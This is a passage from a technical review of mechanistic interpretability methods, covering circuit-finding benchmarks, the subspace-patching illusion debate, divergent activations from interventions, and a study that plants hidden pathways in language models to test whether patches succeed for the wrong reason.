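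Random sampling can bound how common bad cases are. If more than 5% of pairs were worse than some value, the chance that none of 59 random pairs would be is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The worst value among 59 random pairs is therefore an upper limit on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. A similar guarantee for all but one pair in 1,000 needs about 3,000 pairs, and no number of random pairs can rule out a rare failure.

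*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a stronger guarantee. It joins the network and its circuit into one larger network, then uses verification software to prove that the outputs of the two stay close for every input in a continuous region and for every replacement value in a given range. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that region, and a different circuit could meet the same guarantee.

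### Models whose circuit is known

To measure how often a search goes wrong, researchers need models whose real circuits they know. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's results with circuits found by hand, but acknowledged that those circuits probably included extra edges and lacked important ones. Researchers know the real circuits of compiled models such as X-Proportion, but most of these models' weights and activations are zero, so a search that works on them may fail on an ordinary model.

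*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow mechanisms chosen in advance. The mechanism was a compiled program in 85 cases and a simplified IOI circuit in the other. During training, the researchers applied matching interchange interventions to the transformer and its mechanism, and penalised the transformer if the two outputs differed. They also swapped activations in components that were meant to be idle and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

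Each search method ranked the edges and was scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On 16 of the models, ACDC did significantly better than learned masks and simple attribution patching, and about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients. In earlier comparisons against hand-found circuits, there was no clear difference between ACDC and learned masks.

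Some of that difference may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Training to perfect accuracy left very small gradients, which could handicap methods that rely on them. The known circuits are also imperfect, because some components outside them affected the output under zero ablation, though none did under mean ablation.

Mueller and colleagues included one such model, for IOI, in their benchmark. The table shows the results for that model next to the faithfulness of the circuits that the same methods found in GPT-2 small.

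| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small on IOI (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.74 |

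Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but in the model with a known circuit it ranked the edges worse than chance. Mean ablation produced much less faithful circuits than matched prompts did, but ranked the edges slightly better. Because faithfulness and ranking were measured in different models, these results don't prove that faithful circuits have the wrong edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was too slow to run on as many examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. With only one known circuit, small differences in AUROC may also be noise. Still, a method's faithfulness in one model did not reliably predict whether it could find the right edges in another.

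AUROC measures how well a method ranks edges, but a researcher with a finished circuit needs to know how often wrong circuits pass her test. She could estimate this by running her whole search on each InterpBench model and counting how many of the circuits that pass omit edges of the true circuit. The estimate would probably be too low for a language model, because each InterpBench model performs only one task and the penalty on idle components discourages the alternative routes that let so many circuits pass in the XOR networks. Gupta and colleagues accept that results may not carry over to larger models. They treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the right circuit in these models is unlikely to find it in a much larger one.

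## Interventions that work through pathways the model does not normally use

A patch can mislead even when the researcher chose the component in advance and tested it on new prompts. Patching can put the model into an internal state that no ordinary input produces, and later components may respond to that state in ways they never do when the model runs normally. The output can then change exactly as the hypothesis predicts, even though the model doesn't use the patched activation for the task. In Lin and Liu's terms, such a patch violates pathway exclusivity.

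### The subspace illusion

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a head or an MLP block, such as a single direction in its activations that might carry one piece of information. Let h be the activation they want to change, h′ the activation from another input, and v a direction of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of h that lies along v:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

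Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0, so the output normally comes from h₃ alone.

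Two dimensions, h₁ and h₂, are enough to show the problem. An input of 1 gives the point (1, 0) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0). Suppose a researcher runs the model on input 1 and patches in the activation from input 5 along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The points lie 1/√2 and 5/√2 along the diagonal, so the patch moves the activation by 4/√2 in that direction, which adds 2 to each coordinate. The result is (3, 2), a point that no input produces. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the diagonal had stored the input.

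| Patched from x = 5 into x = 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The patch changes the output because the two inputs differ in h₁ and the output depends on h₂. Patching both values in full doesn't change the output, so patching along one direction in the plane appears to have an effect that patching the whole plane does not.

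MLP blocks can contain many such directions. Each block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and converts them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the IOI task, using the MLP block in layer 8 at the end of the prompt. This block sits between the S-Inhibition Heads, which send the signal about the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places, and compared it with a direction learned in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference on new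 names and sentence templates. A value above 100% means that the patch reverses the model's preference on average.

| Patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, where the second row counts only what the Name Mover Heads' queries read, all three patches worked about equally well. In the MLP block, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect, so a successful patch along such a direction is not evidence that the trained block has learned a mechanism.

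The same pattern appears for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole block had almost no effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one block's weights, works even on blocks that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits closely resembled patches that depend on a disconnected part, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

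### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a genuine direction will usually have a disconnected part too, because activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore. Their example is h₃ in the tiny network. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject h₃, even though it is the only direction that carries the answer.

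This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the original test scales the shortened vector back to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that this rescaling makes the problem worse, but the rescaled patch outputs 5, and it also outputs 5 for the diagonal. Because the network has a single output, only one direction affects it. Both vectors reduce to that direction, so this tiny network can't show whether the test works.

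Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. They also point out that a percentage change in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect was still large for one component, because several components usually share a signal and three effects of this size would change the answer.

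In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, so it probably wouldn't work on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and templates for testing. But in the shorter conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-authored both that version and the reply.

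The two groups agree about much of the evidence but disagree about what the MLP block is doing. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, DAS changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The block might do nothing, or it might contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch reveals something real by changing only one of them. In the tiny network, rotating the axes makes the diagonal the direction that carries the input, and neither set of axes is mathematically preferable.

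Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation. They think cancellation is less likely because they expect such a direction in every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they would be surprised if all those blocks were involved. The result with random weights supports their view. But neither paper reports how often patches in ordinary research succeed through pathways the model does not normally use.

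### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked more generally how often interventions produce unnatural states. They call an activation "divergent" if it lies outside the range the model produces on real inputs.

Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs of inputs will produce a divergent activation for any convex shape except a box aligned with the axes.

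Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. They tested each method in only one setting, and they measured the size of the divergence, not how often it led to a wrong conclusion. They stress that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method.

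Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. This happens when the change lies in a direction that later layers don't use, or when those layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

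One example is a small network with three units whose activations can't go below zero. It classifies an input as A if the units add up to more than zero and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. The researcher adds the average difference between A and B to each B input, hoping to turn it into an A.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
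| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would see a perfect score. For the second B, it works through a unit that natural A inputs also activate, but for the first it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input.

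A hidden pathway may also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of this network, a context signal of 0.9 leaves the answers to all natural inputs unchanged but moves the shifted first B into a third class, C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by training DAS to keep its altered activations close to natural ones with the same values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. But a hidden pathway may still be active when divergence is smaller, and they had no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

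### Planting hidden pathways in real models

To test methods for telling the cases apart, researchers need interventions that they know succeeded for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such interventions by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

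Each pathway starts with units placed two or four layers after the intervention. A unit switches on only when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, which Liu and Chen set just above the highest sum any benchmark prompt produced. The units therefore stay off for all these prompts and don't change the model's answers. An intervention that pushes the later layers outside their normal range can switch the units on.

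There were four kinds of pathway. "Silent" pathways use new units that push directly towards an answer. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. "In-range" pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The interventions included whole-activation patches, shifts by an average difference, and several versions of DAS. For every successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathways and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

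#### Distance at the patched activation

One way to identify suspicious interventions is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranks an intervention that succeeds through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Distance from the local shape of the natural activations did no better. On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

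Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. A procedure from Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of a patched activation, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

Researchers already rely on such distances. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, and treats it as pernicious if the patch also had a large enough effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, well within natural variation. That doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, since Liu and Chen's interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism also had small distances. The study has better evidence against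 general disruption, because it made similar changes at several token positions and only those at one position affected the output.

#### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of every later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but force each of those neurons to stay within its range for the answer that the intervention produced.
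3. Measure how much of the margin in favour of that answer disappears.

The score is

HPC = max(0, margin − margin with neurons restricted) / typical natural margin.

In the example from Grant and colleagues, unit 3 is always 0 on natural A inputs. Restricting it to 0 reduces the first shifted B's sum from 0.5 to 0, and the answer goes back to B. The second shifted B passes because its active unit stays within the normal range. HPC also ignores harmless changes in disconnected directions, because these do not reach the later neurons.

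The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed kinds, which push individual neurons out of range.

| Model | Task | Local distance at the patch, all pathways | HPC, visible pathways | HPC, in-range pathways | HPC with projection, in-range pathways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
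| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

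HPC did well on all the visible pathways, but Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check because the test checks for exactly the kind of activity they planted. It mostly missed the in-range pathways, which are harder to detect. The disc example shows why. Both coordinates of (1, 1) lie between −1 and 1, so a test that checks each coordinate separately does not detect that the point is outside the disc.

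The last column shows a version of HPC that first moves the later activations towards combinations that occur naturally. It helped in most settings for the larger models but remained near chance for pronouns in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B.

Individual scores are also noisy. Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and random seed on a different graphics processor. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. HPC's advantage over distance measures appeared in every model, so it is more reliable than any single number in the table.

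#### Searches that find the planted pathway

DAS made the problem much worse when Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways. On the pronoun task, the planted pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the agreement task, that share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS adjusts its direction to produce the desired answer, and its objective does not favour the model's own mechanism over an easier route.

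Liu and Chen then prevented the search from using the directions with the most natural variation or the direction that DAS had found in the original model, so any success would probably have to come from somewhere else. In GPT-2 small, the restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples with visible pathways, and the planted pathways supplied most of the margin every time.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers improved ordinary DAS in GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen haven't tested it on the larger models.

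### What happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show which tests can detect a hidden route, but not how often researchers encounter one. Liu and Chen therefore also ran HPC on the original models, and added the IOI task for three of them. They considered a success suspect if HPC exceeded 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin.

At most 0.8% of successes from whole-activation patches, average-difference shifts and unrestricted DAS were suspect in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Restricted DAS also had no suspect successes when Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, along with the original DAS direction. It succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples across three tasks, for a total of 2,232 successes. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and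 colleagues would expect.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the successes from restricted DAS on agreement were suspect, whether one main direction was excluded (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155). All the suspect cases came from interventions at the final token and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed out of range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without planted pathways they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong. Restricting neurons may also set off compensation in later layers, which would distort the score.

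They measured what this check can detect by applying the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. Finding almost no suspect successes is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks don't depend heavily on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of in-range values.

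HPC also restricts only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP block. It could also miss smaller contributions, since a hidden pathway can decide a close case even if it contributes less than a typical margin.

### What to report with a successful patch

Interventions that search for a direction that produces the desired answer are the most likely to work through pathways the model does not normally use, especially when they search the hidden values of an MLP block. The risk increases when the training set is small or when restrictions keep the search away from the model's main signal. Multiplying a patch beyond its natural size is also risky. When Liu and Chen multiplied patches in this way, using DAS directions learned in the original models, planted visible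 pathways accounted for most of the margin in many of the successful pronoun cases.

Replacing a whole activation with its value from a matched prompt is safer, because the model produces that value naturally. None of the whole-activation patches in the unmodified models was suspect. The combination of activations can still be unnatural, because the patched component's value comes from one prompt and the other components' values come from another. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because earlier components at that position can't send information around it.

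*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, advises testing natural pathways and component-specific effects, because a successful intervention need not recover the computation the model normally performs. For a learned direction, the easiest check is to patch the whole activation that contains it and report both results. In the IOI experiment, patching the direction gave 46.7% and patching the whole MLP block gave −8%, so any reader shown both results would have had reason to doubt the direction. The mismatch doesn't prove that the direction is spurious, since two real signals might cancel out, but the researcher should then identify those signals. Repeating the search with random weights in that block can serve as a further control.

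The researcher should report how much of the effect survives when later neurons stay within their natural ranges, and which layers, positions and components she restricted. Planting a pathway in the same model would show how often her check catches a wrong mechanism. The distance between patched and natural activations is worth reporting as a description of the intervention, but a small distance isn't a reason to trust the intervention.

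The evidence a researcher needs depends on her claim. If she claims only that a patch can control the model's answer, it doesn't matter whether the patch works through a pathway the model normally uses. She should still test the patch in varied contexts, because a dormant change may appear only in some of them. If she claims that the model itself uses the patched direction to reach its answer, she also needs evidence from unpatched runs, such as which components write to that direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues provided this evidence for their residual-stream direction. The S-Inhibition Heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.
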